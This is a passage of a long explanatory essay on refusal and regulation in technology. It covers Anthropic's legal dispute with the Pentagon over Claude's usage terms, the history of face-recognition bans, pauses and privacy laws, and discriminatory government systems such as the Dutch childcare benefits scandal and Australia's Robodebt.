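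The other case, in the federal appeals court in Washington, concerned a broader law from 2018. On 25 September the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts. The majority read the law to cover anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its function. It accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why". Anthropic had pointed out that it had no kill switch. The judges answered that it shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon could not keep using old ones. They also rejected the free-speech claim, reasoning that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term rather than for its opinions.

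The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the law targeted deceptive sabotage, not a supplier that openly enforces its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Her warning matters for OpenAI. If being able to make a model refuse lawful work makes a supplier a risk, a company that runs and updates its own filters would seem to qualify more easily than Anthropic did. Those filters are the most effective control a company has, but keeping them could then get it labeled a risk.

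On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse thought it would probably succeed (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026)). The exclusion remains in force in the meantime. Neither court suggested that the Pentagon has to buy from Anthropic.

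#### What the refusal changed

The sixth condition, that no rival takes the work, failed within hours of Hegseth's post, when OpenAI announced its own deal. xAI and Google also accepted "any lawful use" terms.

The refusal had some indirect effect. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, and a boycott of ChatGPT helped make Claude the most popular app in Apple's store. Under that pressure, OpenAI got the Pentagon to add the clause on domestic surveillance. Without Anthropic's example, OpenAI's users would have had less reason to object and no obvious alternative to switch to. But the terms Google signed eight weeks later were weaker.

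### Whether a refusal usurps elected government

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and insisted that the president and the American people would decide, "not unelected tech executives". One can dislike how he treated Anthropic and still think he had a point. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Somebody has to decide which uses of AI in war and surveillance are acceptable.
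2. In a democracy, that authority belongs to elected governments acting within the law. Nobody elected AI companies' engineers or executives.
3. The American government has decided that it may use AI for anything the law permits.
4. A company that withholds its technology from some lawful uses puts its own judgement in place of the government's.

On this view, the refusal takes over a decision that belongs to voters and their representatives. Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* asks what should determine what is allowed, if not laws. The argument is strong partly because it holds even if the government is wrong. People who support Anthropic's refusal may object to the next executive who acts on conscience. Few people would want a country's defence to depend on one businessman's opinion of it, but in 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to switch on his Starlink satellite service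 near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet.

#### Declining to sell

Declining to sell something is not a veto. Anthropic's refusal stopped the Pentagon from using Claude for surveillance, but not from using other AI, and Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors to choose from. Governments usually get what they need by offering terms that suppliers can turn down, and a supplier that has to accept any lawful terms is not really a party to a contract.

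Defenders of the Pentagon can answer that this works only while other suppliers exist. If one company has the best model, or if all of them refuse together, the government cannot simply buy elsewhere. The military had also built Claude into its operations by the time of the dispute, and withdrawing a system in use is closer to a veto than refusing to sell it in the first place. The appeals court's majority had a similar worry.

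When an engineer declines to write the face matcher, her manager can give the work to someone else, so her refusal doesn't usurp the authority of elected officials, but it probably doesn't prevent harm either. If a refusal works because nobody else can do the job, it starts to look like the private veto that Hegseth described. Turner's hope that the whole industry would refuse is therefore harder to reconcile with elected government.

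A united refusal by companies is still compatible with democracy, because Congress can openly override it by passing a law that compels them to supply what the military needs. The Defense Production Act already allows some compulsion. Members would have to vote for the new law and defend it, and courts could review it. A company that declined to sell and then obeyed such a law would not have usurped the government's authority.

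#### Law that lags behind

It is also doubtful that "the government" had decided anything in the sense the third premise requires. Hegseth wrote "any lawful use" into a memo, and Congress never voted for it. The laws that define lawful use mostly predate models that can read millions of messages or combine scattered purchases and phone locations into a profile of one person. Legislators may have left some kinds of data collection unregulated because they assumed no agency had enough analysts to use all the data. Amodei made essentially this argument about surveillance.

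One reply is that noticing a gap in the law doesn't give anyone the authority to fill it. Amodei can guess what Congress would have wanted, but so can Hegseth, who answers to an elected president. If the law is out of date, Anthropic can lobby to change it like anyone else. This is a fair objection to a company that claims to speak for the public, but a weaker one to a company that only withholds a new capability until Congress has considered it, since Congress can end the wait whenever it likes.

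Critics of Anthropic should also be uneasy about OpenAI's deal. Any safeguards in it came out of hurried private talks without congressional oversight, according to an expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026). If companies should not decide how the military may use AI, that also rules out settling the question privately with one official. Tillipman concludes that neither side's contract terms can replace public law.

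#### When the customer needs restraint

Constitutions limit elected governments because elected governments sometimes abuse their power. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the Pentagon makes the initial decision about what is lawful, and much of what it does with the models is secret. If a model searches a person's phone records, she will probably never find out, so she can't sue. In the Anthropic dispute, a federal judge found that the government had broken the law and violated the Constitution. The appeals court later sided with the government under a different statute, but said it had "no quarrel" with the judge's reading of the narrower statute.

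The people affected may also have no vote. Most of the Palestinians whose calls Unit 8200 recorded cannot vote in Israeli elections, so Israel's elected government could not claim their consent when it stored the calls on Microsoft's servers.

Those who trust elected governments more than companies have good answers here too. Palestinians don't elect Microsoft's board either. Executives answer mainly to shareholders and can drop a principle for money, as several have. A government that abuses surveillance at least faces courts, inspectors general, journalists and eventually voters. If those checks are weak, the remedy is to strengthen them rather than add companies as an unaccountable check.

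That argument is a better case for new laws than for punishing companies that refuse. Turner seems to have agreed, because his proposal would let Google retire its limits once Congress passed adequate ones. But Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) found that, as of late April 2026, legislators had made little progress, so the Pentagon was using the models and deciding for itself which uses were lawful.

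## Bans and privacy statutes: the case of face recognition

Congress has not settled what the Pentagon may do with AI models, but legislators in many places have voted on face recognition. They did so in the same few years that employees protested against it, researchers tested it, and three large companies stopped selling it to American police. The effects of these actions on the same technology can therefore be compared.

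### The Amazon letter

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells an image-analysis service called Rekognition that can compare a face with a collection of photographs. In May 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) revealed that Amazon had been marketing it to police forces. A month later a group of employees sent a letter to Jeff Bezos, then the chief executive, which Gizmodo published in full. They asked Amazon to stop selling face recognition to law enforcement, stop hosting Palantir and other partners that helped ICE, and disclose which police agencies used its services. They also wanted "a choice in what we build, and a say in how it is used".

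More than 100 people signed at first, including senior engineers, according to Business Insider. They also had outside support. That same week, the ACLU delivered 150,000 petition signatures, a letter from nearly 70 organisations and another from Amazon shareholders (ACLU's *Letter from Shareholders to Amazon CEO Jeff Bezos regarding Rekognition* (2018)). By October, more than 450 people had signed, according to BuzzFeed News' *Amazon Execs Addressed Concerns About Amazon Rekognition And ICE*. That was less than one in a thousand of Amazon's employees, though many of the others worked in warehouses.

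At a staff meeting in November 2018, Andy Jassy, who ran AWS, defended Rekognition's value to its customers, including the police. He said that Amazon would cut off anyone who broke its terms of service, and that in a democracy the government should help to set the rules. An employee complained to BuzzFeed News that terms of service work only "post-mortem", after somebody has come to harm. Jassy was right that setting rules was the government's job, but Amazon kept selling Rekognition to the police while it waited for them.

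### What the audits changed

Outside researchers had more effect on the products. In February 2018, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru 2018) reported tests of three commercial systems, made by IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The error rate for lighter-skinned men was at most 0.8 per cent in every system. For darker-skinned women the rates were 20.8, 34.5 and 34.7 per cent, and for women with the darkest skin two of the systems were wrong more than 46 per cent of the time, hardly better than chance (MIT News).

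A follow-up study, *Actionable Auditing*, found that all three companies had released new versions within seven months, cutting errors for darker-skinned women by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's software, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31 per cent of these women, according to Biometric Update. No petition had such a quick, measurable effect on a face-analysis product.

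The companies may have fixed only the problems that researchers had publicized. *Saving Face* (2020) reports another audit of gender classification. Microsoft and Amazon, which had both faced public audits of that task, each had error rates for lighter-skinned men and darker-skinned women that differed by half a percentage point or less. The gap at Clarifai, the start-up that Liz O'Sullivan left, was 19.1 points.

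Guessing someone's gender is also a different task from finding a suspect. In 2018 the ACLU ran a test closer to police work, using Amazon's Rekognition to compare members of Congress with criminal mug shots, and got 28 false matches. Amazon objected that the ACLU had used a confidence threshold of 80 per cent, lower than the company recommended for the police, but police officers can choose a low threshold too. In 2019 the American standards agency NIST tested 189 face-matching algorithms and found that many produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for some racial groups as for others. Because all these tests measured errors, they could not help people who objected to surveillance even when it was accurate.

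### The pauses of June 2020

The companies did not pause sales until the nationwide protests that followed a police officer's murder of George Floyd in May 2020. On 8 June IBM told Congress that it would no longer offer general-purpose face recognition. Two days later Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use, saying that this "might give Congress enough time" to pass rules (Fortune (2020)). Microsoft promised on 11 June not to sell the technology to American police until the country had a law grounded in human rights.

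The 2018 letter and the audits probably made these decisions easier, because the criticisms were familiar by then and the companies knew that some of their staff shared them. But two years of protest had not been enough without a national crisis. The pauses also cost the companies little revenue, since BuzzFeed News had named only two places where police were using Rekognition, Orlando and a county in Oregon.

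Two of the three pauses are still in force, at least formally. Amazon extended its moratorium indefinitely in 2021, and the AWS terms of May 2026 still include it. Microsoft's *What is the Azure Face service?* repeats the 2020 promise, and customers must agree not to use the service for an American police department.

Amazon's pause is narrower than it first appeared. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* compared archived copies of the terms and found that by 26 June 2020, about two weeks after announcing the pause, Amazon had limited it to "criminal investigations". The pause also covers only the face-comparison feature, and only "police departments". The same terms set conditions for "law enforcement agencies" that use this feature in criminal investigations, which suggests that some agencies still may. In January 2024 the Justice Department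 disclosed that the FBI was starting to use Rekognition to find weapons, nudity and other content in images. Amazon said this did not break the moratorium, but did not tell reporters whether the moratorium applies to the FBI. A former employee has also alleged in a British lawsuit that Amazon sold face recognition to police in the UK, which the company denies (Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition*).

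IBM returned to face recognition in 2023. Wilding's *IBM promised to back off facial recognition* describes a £54.7 million contract to build a biometrics platform for the British Home Office, whose last stage is face matching for the police. The platform compares one photograph with a whole database, which IBM in 2020 had called the type of face recognition most likely to be used for mass surveillance and racial profiling. The company replied that the platform can't process video, so nobody could use it to pick faces out of a crowd, and that it no longer offers "general purpose" face recognition. That defence may be accurate, but if so, a company can keep a promise it wrote for itself and still build the type of face recognition it had warned about.

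#### The sellers who stayed

Amazon was never the police's main supplier. Specialists such as NEC and Idemia kept selling, as did Clearview AI, a New York start-up that had copied billions of photographs from social media and other websites without asking the people in them. An officer who uploads a photo of a stranger to Clearview gets back matching pictures with links to where they appeared. Clearview's chief executive said in the week of the pauses that the company would stay in the market, and it has since sold searches to many American police forces and federal agencies.

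So the sixth condition, that no rival takes the work, failed here too. This time three of the world's best-known technology companies had stopped within four days of one another, and the police still easily found a supplier.

### City bans

A city can avoid the problem of rival suppliers by forbidding its own police to use the technology. San Francisco was the first to do this, in May 2019. Its ordinance bars city departments from acquiring or using face recognition, or information obtained from it, whichever company sells it. Oakland, Boston and more than a dozen other places passed similar rules over the next two years. In 2020 Portland, Oregon, also forbade private businesses to use face recognition in places open to the public.

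If an engineer refuses to build a face matcher, her manager can reassign the work, and a competitor can offer a better product. But if a city bans its police from using face recognition, neither her employer nor the competitor can lawfully sell them the product.

Police have got around the bans by asking other agencies to run face searches for them. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco officers had done this at least five times since the ban, without getting a match. Police in Austin, Texas, had received the results of at least 13 searches since 2020 from a force in a nearby town. An unrestricted big-city force would run many more searches than this, so the bans probably prevented far more than they missed. But the Post could count only searches that left a written record, so it would have missed any requests made only by phone. San Francisco residents can ask a court to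 enforce the ordinance against the police, but a breach carries no fine.

City bans also don't bind federal agents. Since 2025 immigration officers have been able to scan people's faces in the street with a phone app, including in San Francisco. In September 2026 members of Congress reintroduced a moratorium that would bar federal agencies from using biometric surveillance without Congress's explicit authorisation (Kimery, 2026, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*). Earlier versions did not pass. Microsoft said its pause would last until there was a national law, and more than six years later Congress has not passed one.

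#### Repeal

Some bans did not last. New Orleans passed one in December 2020 and reversed it in July 2022, after a rise in violent crime. Virginia's ban on local police use lasted a year. California banned face recognition on police body cameras for three years from 2020, then let the ban expire.

New Orleans replaced its ban with a rule that let officers search only for specific suspects in violent crimes and required them to report each search to the council. In 2025 The Washington Post revealed that a private network of cameras had been scanning the city's streets for two years and sending alerts to officers' phones whenever it detected a wanted person. The police had not told the council about the arrests that followed. A breach of a complete ban is easier to notice than a breach of a rule with exceptions, because under a complete ban any search is a violation.

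Companies can also influence what replaces a ban. Fortune (2020) reported that when Microsoft announced its pause, the ACLU accused it of supporting state bills that would "legitimize and expand" police face recognition. Washington State had passed such a law that March, sponsored by a senator who also worked for Microsoft. The law requires police to get a warrant for continuous tracking, except in emergencies. Microsoft could fairly say that it was asking for regulation, as its critics had, but a company can want a law partly because it would make selling face recognition to the police respectable again.

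### Illinois and the right to sue

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 regulates the collection of face data rather than its use in searches. Before a private company records the geometry of a person's face, it must tell that person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get their written consent. It may not sell the data. People whose rights are violated can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent, or $5,000 if it acted recklessly or intentionally. In 2019 the state's supreme court ruled that they can sue without showing any injury beyond the violation itself.

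That last point matters for surveillance because a person whose face has been scanned has usually lost no money. The fixed sums also give lawyers a reason to look for violations. Suppose a shop scans 10,000 customers without consent. If a court finds it negligent, it owes $10 million. Even if the owner sees only a one in ten chance of being sued and losing, the expected cost of scanning is $1 million. Under a ban with no penalty, the expected financial cost is zero, however likely the owner is to be caught.

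Texas has had a similar law since 2009, but only the state's attorney general can enforce it, and that office brought no case until 2022. Meta then paid $1.4 billion to settle. Private lawyers in Illinois had already won $650 million from Meta over Facebook's photo-tagging feature. Facebook shut the feature down in 2021 and deleted more than a billion people's face data. AWS now tells Rekognition's customers that the Illinois act may apply to them (*Biometric Notice and Consent Terms*, 2024).

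Clearview could hardly comply with a consent rule, because it had no contact with the people in its database. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner et al., 2026) recounts that Clearview argued an Illinois law did not apply to a New York company, and that a court rejected this argument. In a 2022 settlement with the ACLU, Clearview agreed never to offer its database to most private companies in the United States, and not to sell to anyone in Illinois, including the police, for five years. One state's statute had closed most of a national market to Clearview, which is more than any employee protest against face recognition has achieved.

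But Clearview could keep its main customers, the police in the other 49 states and the federal government. The Illinois part of the settlement ends in 2027, and the act exempts public bodies and contractors working for them. In 2025 a federal judge approved a second settlement, over the objections of more than 20 state attorneys general. Clearview did not have the cash to pay the people in its database, so the settlement gave them a 23 per cent stake in the company, worth about $52 million at the time. They will therefore get more money if the company they sued does well.

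Businesses complain, with some reason, that the act punishes harmless conduct. Many of the lawsuits concern employees who clock in with a fingerprint. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that each scan counts as a separate violation, and the hamburger chain White Castle estimated that it might owe $17 billion. Legislators amended the act in 2024 so that each person can recover only once, which removed the most excessive penalties but kept the right to sue.

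### The order against Rite Aid

Most states have nothing like the Illinois act. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act there under a general law against unfair business practices, as it did with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. From 2012 Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of shops to spot people it suspected of past shoplifting. According to the FTC, the system produced thousands of false matches, more often in Black and Asian neighbourhoods. The FTC also said that staff followed customers around, told them to leave or searched them, and that one of those searched was an 11-year-old girl.

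In December 2023 an FTC order barred Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition for security. The company also had to delete the photographs it had collected and any algorithms it had built from them. This remedy is more thorough than a fine, because a company that pays a fine can keep using what it built.

The order came late, though. Rite Aid had stopped using the technology in July 2020 (Gadgets 360, 2021), the month Reuters published an investigation of it. The FTC imposed no fine, and Rite Aid was already bankrupt. It closed its last shops in 2025, three years before the ban was due to end. The order bound no other retailer. It did warn the industry that careless face recognition can be unlawful, but the risk of enforcement depends on who runs the FTC.

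### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has the widest prohibitions of any law discussed here. Article 5 has banned several practices since 2 February 2025. Nobody may use AI to build a face recognition database by scraping photographs indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras, which is how Clearview built its own. Employers and schools may not use AI to read people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Companies that break these bans risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

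The article also forbids the police to use face recognition to identify people in public places in real time, with three exceptions. They may use it to find missing people and victims of crimes such as kidnapping, to counter a terrorist threat or an imminent danger to life, and to search for suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A country has to pass its own law before its police can use any of the exceptions, and a judge or an independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency the police may start without approval, but they must ask for it within 24 hours. If the judge or authority refuses, the police must stop and delete the data.

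These conditions are serious, but they still let the police install the cameras and matching software, which they need in order to search for a kidnapped child. Once the equipment is in place, only procedural requirements prevent wider use. The act does not cover national security at all.

The ban covers only "real time" identification, which leaves another large gap. If officers film a demonstration and run the faces through a database the next day, they have to meet only the act's lighter duties for high-risk systems. In March 2025 Hungary allowed its police to use face recognition to identify and fine people who attended banned events, including the Budapest Pride march. Civil liberties groups argued that this broke Article 5. Whether it did depends partly on how quickly the police run the search, though the speed makes no difference to someone deciding whether it is safe to march.

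#### Collecting the fines

Authorities could not impose fines under Article 5 until August 2025, and many member states missed that month's deadline for naming the authorities responsible. No fine was publicly known by the end of that year.

The EU's older privacy law gives a better idea of what enforcement may look like. Regulators in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands have fined Clearview a total of roughly €95 million for collecting Europeans' faces. Pi and colleagues found that the company has largely avoided paying. Clearview argues that European law doesn't reach an American company with no office or customers in the EU, and it has no assets there that a regulator could seize. Pi and colleagues compare this with an American copyright case against Anthropic. In both cases the harm was well documented and opponents were organised, but only the writers suing Anthropic could go to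 a court that could make the company pay.

Regulators have more success with the police forces that use face recognition than with the companies that sell it, because a national police force can't claim to be outside its own country's jurisdiction. In 2021 Sweden's privacy authority fined the national police 2.5 million kronor (about €250,000) because officers had used Clearview unlawfully. Under the AI Act, however, each country decides how far its own public bodies can be fined.

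### Britain's expansion

British police already have a tool much like the one the engineer refused to build. An officer can upload a picture of a suspect and compare it with more than 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. In September 2024 a government laboratory told police chiefs that the system was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under.

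The system scores each possible match and shows only those above a threshold, so police chiefs ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. Documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained for *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* show that the share of searches producing a possible match then fell from 56 to 14 per cent. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the order a month later. In a later test, the system at some settings wrongly matched Black women almost 100 times as often as white women.

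Even if an engineer had stayed on that project to make it fairer and done everything right, the customer could still have undone her work by lowering the match threshold. The police had a reason to lower it, because a higher threshold also hides some correct matches, and they say officers check every result. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, though nobody knows how many people they had questioned by mistake.

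Parliament has never passed a law about police face recognition, so forces rely on a mix of general powers and data protection rules. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live face recognition unlawfully, in breach of privacy and equality law. The force paused its use of the technology and later resumed it. Police also searched the photographs of 46 million passport holders for years without telling the public (Liberty Investigates' *Police secretly conducting facial recognition searches of passport database*).

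The government now wants more face recognition and more rules. It has paid to triple the number of vans with live cameras. In November, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced a dedicated law, a binding code and a watchdog that could, in extreme cases, ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. The biometrics commissioner supports the plan but wants legislators to define the safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). The replacement for the biased algorithm was due in 2026 but will now reach forces from next year.

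Supporters of elected government can reasonably cite Britain as a country that has considered face recognition and wants it. The Home Office says its public consultation found strong support. Fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London, led to 173 arrests in about six months, some for rape and kidnap. Recorded crime there fell by 10.5 per cent from the previous year, but without a comparison with similar areas, it is impossible to tell how much of the fall was due to the cameras. Civil liberties groups call the live cameras "indiscriminate" (TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws*), and they are designed to scan everyone who walks past. A statute that permits this will bind every police force and seller, and make face recognition much harder for an objector to challenge.

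### What a statute adds

San Francisco's ban stops the city's police from using face recognition from any seller, whereas Amazon's pause restrains only Amazon. This wider reach is the clearest advantage of legislation over anything an employee or a company can do, and it doesn't depend on anyone's goodwill.

Laws do not always last longer than corporate promises. Amazon's and Microsoft's pauses have already outlived the bans in New Orleans and Virginia by years. But executives cannot repeal a statute themselves. Amazon narrowed its moratorium by editing a web page, whereas New Orleans had to hold a public vote to repeal its ban, and residents could attend and argue.

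Neither advantage matters much unless someone can detect and punish violations. Reporters exposed the searches in Austin and the cameras in New Orleans. The Illinois act has changed companies' behaviour more than most such laws because it gives private lawyers a financial reason to look for violations, and its penalties are large enough to hurt. Clearview's European fines are also large, but no one has found a way to collect them.

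Engineers can help detect violations, since they may see the search logs long before a reporter does. A ban also makes it safer for them to speak out or refuse, because they can point to a law, which Grace Pierce could not do.

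## Discriminatory systems: ignored warnings, audits and liability

Discrimination is usually harder to see from inside a project than the harm the engineer saw when she refused to build a face matcher. When a benefits office builds a score to detect fraud, one engineer cleans the old case files, another trains a model on them, a manager chooses the score above which the office investigates a family, and a minister decides what happens to families who fail the investigation. This is the problem of many hands again, but engineers have less to object to because none of these tasks looks wrong, even to someone who knows what the system is for. The unfairness may come from the files, the cut-off or the minister's policy, and it appears only when somebody compares the results for thousands of families.

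### A score that passes its checks

Imagine an office that scores 1,000 families in group A and 1,000 in group B. In each group, 100 families are cheating. These are invented results:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating and flagged | 20 | 90 |
| Cheating but missed | 80 | 10 |
| Honest but flagged | 20 | 90 |
| Honest and cleared | 880 | 810 |

The score classifies 90 per cent of the families in each group correctly. A flag is also equally reliable in both groups, since half of the flagged families really are cheating. An engineer who ran only those two checks would find nothing to object to. But the score wrongly flags 90 of the 900 honest families in group B (10 per cent) and only 20 of the 900 in group A (about 2 per cent). An honest family in group B is therefore 4.5 times as likely to face an investigation as one in group A. Most of the mistakes in group A are missed cheats,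 who have no reason to complain.

This could happen without anyone telling the model to look for group B. If inspectors have concentrated on that group for years, the old files will hold many examples of how its members cheat and very few of how group A's members do.

The engineer could raise the cut-off for group B, which would spare some honest families but miss more cheats, and somebody would have to decide how many missed cheats to accept. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova also proved in 2017 that if two groups cheat at different rates, an imperfect score can't be equally reliable when it flags people in either group and also wrongly flag the same share of honest people and miss the same share of cheats in each. An engineer who calls the score unfair may therefore be told that it is fair by another reasonable definition.

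An engineer may not be able to compare a system's results across ethnic groups, because many organisations either don't record ethnicity or don't let engineers see it. People who deal with the affected families or know the law tend to notice problems first, as in the Dutch and Australian benefits scandals.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents can get a childcare allowance, which the tax office pays in advance and checks afterwards. In 2004 the Council of State, which advises on bills, recommended a hardship clause for extreme cases. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), a report by the Dutch House of Representatives, recounts that the cabinet declined because an office paying so many benefits had to work like a machine. In 2013 the media exposed a Bulgarian gang that had claimed other benefits using fake addresses, and politicians demanded a crackdown. The tax office got €25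 million for extra checks but had to recoup that sum every year by awarding fewer benefits incorrectly, which gave it a financial reason to find mistakes.

The office used a self-learning model to choose which applications its staff should check by hand. One of the model's several dozen indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. A separate team looked for childcare agencies suspected of organising fraud. The office then stopped the allowances of an agency's customers all at once, before investigating them individually. If a parent had made an administrative error or had not paid their own contribution in full, the office could reclaim the whole year's allowance. It refused personal repayment plans to parents it considered grossly negligent, who had to repay everything within 24 months or risk losing their cars and homes.

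If an engineer had objected to the citizenship indicator and got it removed, the selection would have been fairer. But the model only selected whom to check. Most of the harm came from a rule that no engineer could have changed, under which one error cost a parent the whole allowance.

Officials at the social affairs ministry warned as early as August 2013 that full repayment was a very severe penalty for parents who hadn't known they were breaking a rule. The best-known warning came in March 2017, when Sandra Palmen, a senior lawyer in the benefits office, wrote a memo about some 300 parents who had lost their allowances. According to NL Times' *Top officials lied in childcare allowance scandal investigation* (2021), she called the office's conduct "reproachable" and unlawful and said the parents should get compensation.

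Somebody seems to have considered Palmen's memo and said no, although people usually say that the benefits office ignored it. PwC's *Reconstructie en tijdlijn van het 'memo Palmen'* (2021), an investigation of what happened to the memo, quotes comments from 2020 in which an official recalled that the office had rejected the proposal to stop the case. The finance ministry later confirmed to Dutch media that it had received a "signal" that someone may have deliberately misplaced the memo, the Curaçao Chronicle reported. Palmen had understood the problem, had the right expertise and told the right people, but she had no power to make them act.

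#### Who did make them act

In August 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the office's treatment of 232 families. Ministers considered this an isolated case. Reporters at RTL Nieuws and Trouw investigated from 2018 onward, and a few members of parliament kept asking questions. In November 2019 an advisory committee concluded that the office had been institutionally biased, and the government agreed to compensate the parents discussed in Palmen's memo, more than two and a half years after she wrote it.

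The courts were slow too. For years the Council of State, which is also the country's highest administrative court, upheld the rule that a parent could lose the entire benefit over one error, and it reversed its position only in October 2019. Before then, a parent who followed the usual advice to appeal would probably have lost. The parliamentary inquiry concluded that administrative judges had helped to sustain a ruthless system that went beyond what the law required.

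The parliamentary inquiry had left the risk profiles out of its work, but the data protection authority examined the model. In 2020 it found that the use of nationality had been improper and discriminatory, at least from March 2016 to October 2018, and a year later it fined the tax office €2.75 million. The fine probably had little effect on the tax office, since one part of the state was paying another. The finding was more useful, because only a body with the power to inspect the model could have made it.

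That inquiry published its findings in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned a month later. RTL and Trouw then reported that two top officials had attended a 2019 meeting where Palmen's memo was discussed, although they had told the inquiry under oath that they did not know of it.

The tax office has admitted giving 11,000 people extra scrutiny because they had dual nationality, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). Social workers removed more than 1,600 children from affected families. NL Times (2026) reports that the government at first expected several thousand victims but has compensated 44,000 people, with a standard payment of €30,000. Anonymous sources now claim that at least 20,000 of these people weren't victims, and that senior officials and politicians repeatedly disregarded internal warnings about this. If they are right,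 the government has failed to listen to its staff for a second time, although this time the parents benefited. In December 2024 Palmen became the junior minister responsible for compensation.

#### SyRI

In February 2020 a Dutch court stopped a different fraud system before it caused a scandal. System Risk Indication, or SyRI, let public bodies combine data about people's work, taxes, benefits, debts and housing, and flag those who seemed likely to be committing fraud. Officials used it in poor neighbourhoods. Civil liberties groups, a trade union federation and two well-known writers sued the state.

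The District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life. The state had kept the risk model secret, so people could not check how it worked, and the state did not tell them when the system flagged them. The court reasoned that SyRI might discriminate, and that nobody could tell whether the state had prevented this without seeing the model, but it did not find that SyRI actually discriminated. The state lost because it had not shown that the system was safe, much as the drug company Merrell had not shown that thalidomide was safe.

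The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended. The ruling did not depend on an engineer refusing to work on the system or a family proving that it had suffered. But the judgment dealt only with SyRI's legislation. The tax office's model was a separate system, and in 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a broader law on sharing data to fight crime and fraud, which critics call "Super SyRI".

### Robodebt

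The system behind Australia's scandal used simple division, not machine learning. Unemployed people and students there receive benefits that depend on their earnings each fortnight. From 2015, the Department of Human Services took the annual income employers had reported to the tax office, spread it evenly over the year or the reported period of employment, and compared the result with what people had declared.

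For example, a student might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when she claims benefits and truthfully reports no income. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year. Averaged over 26 fortnights, that is A$1,000 each, so she appears to have concealed A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she had no work. Averaging gives the correct figure for someone with a steady wage, so the errors fell on people with irregular work, who are also the most likely to move on and off benefits.

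The department had previously treated such mismatches as a reason to check a file, and staff reviewed about 20,000 a year by hand. Under the new scheme, it planned to process 866,857 and required recipients to prove they owed nothing, sometimes for work done five years earlier. Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), which reprints part of the official inquiry, adds that the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months.

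#### The doubts inside

In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which required actual fortnightly income. In February 2015 officials told two ministers that the scheme would need new legislation. By 3 March the cabinet proposal stated that no new legislation was needed, and did not mention averaging. The cabinet's spending committee approved the proposal that month.

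The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior manager, Mark Withnell, had intentionally misled officials at the other department while they were preparing the proposal. Less senior staff had doubts. Tenille Collins, an assistant director, was uneasy that the plan was going forward without being tested with policy, legal or outside experts. According to Macdonald's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (2023), a director shared her reservations but felt that he had no time. Other public servants told the Royal Commission anonymously that they had felt silenced, and some left the service, but the scheme continued.

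In September 2016 the department began sending out 20,000 notices a week. By late January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those it had put through the online system. Newspapers reported many demonstrably wrong debts and one young man's suicide. The Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an investigation, and a lawyer at Social Services produced new advice, citing no statute or case, that averaging was acceptable as a last resort. The Royal Commission found that managers had put pressure on the lawyer, and *'Compromised' in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* (Neilson, 2023) describes the commission's wider criticism of the departments' legal teams. The managers had obtained another legal opinion, much as a manager can replace an engineer who refuses to do the work.

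When the Ombudsman asked for earlier advice, officials gave him the 2014 document and falsely told him that the scheme had changed since then. In April 2017 he reported that the scheme complied with the law, and ministers cited his report for the next two years.

#### The tribunal and the courts

Some people appealed to a tribunal and won. In 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor and tribunal member, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The Canberra Times reported that another 114 decisions accepted averaging, but the Royal Commission found that the tribunal had not considered the relevant law in those cases.

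The department did not appeal Carney's decisions. It corrected the debts of the people who had won and went on averaging everyone else's income. An appeal would have gone to a higher level of the tribunal and might have settled the question for everybody. The tribunal did not publish decisions at Carney's level, so other recipients did not know that the argument had worked. In 2018 an article by Carney about the scheme helped prompt Social Services to consult an outside law firm. The firm advised in a draft that averaging was unlawful, and the department never asked for a final version.

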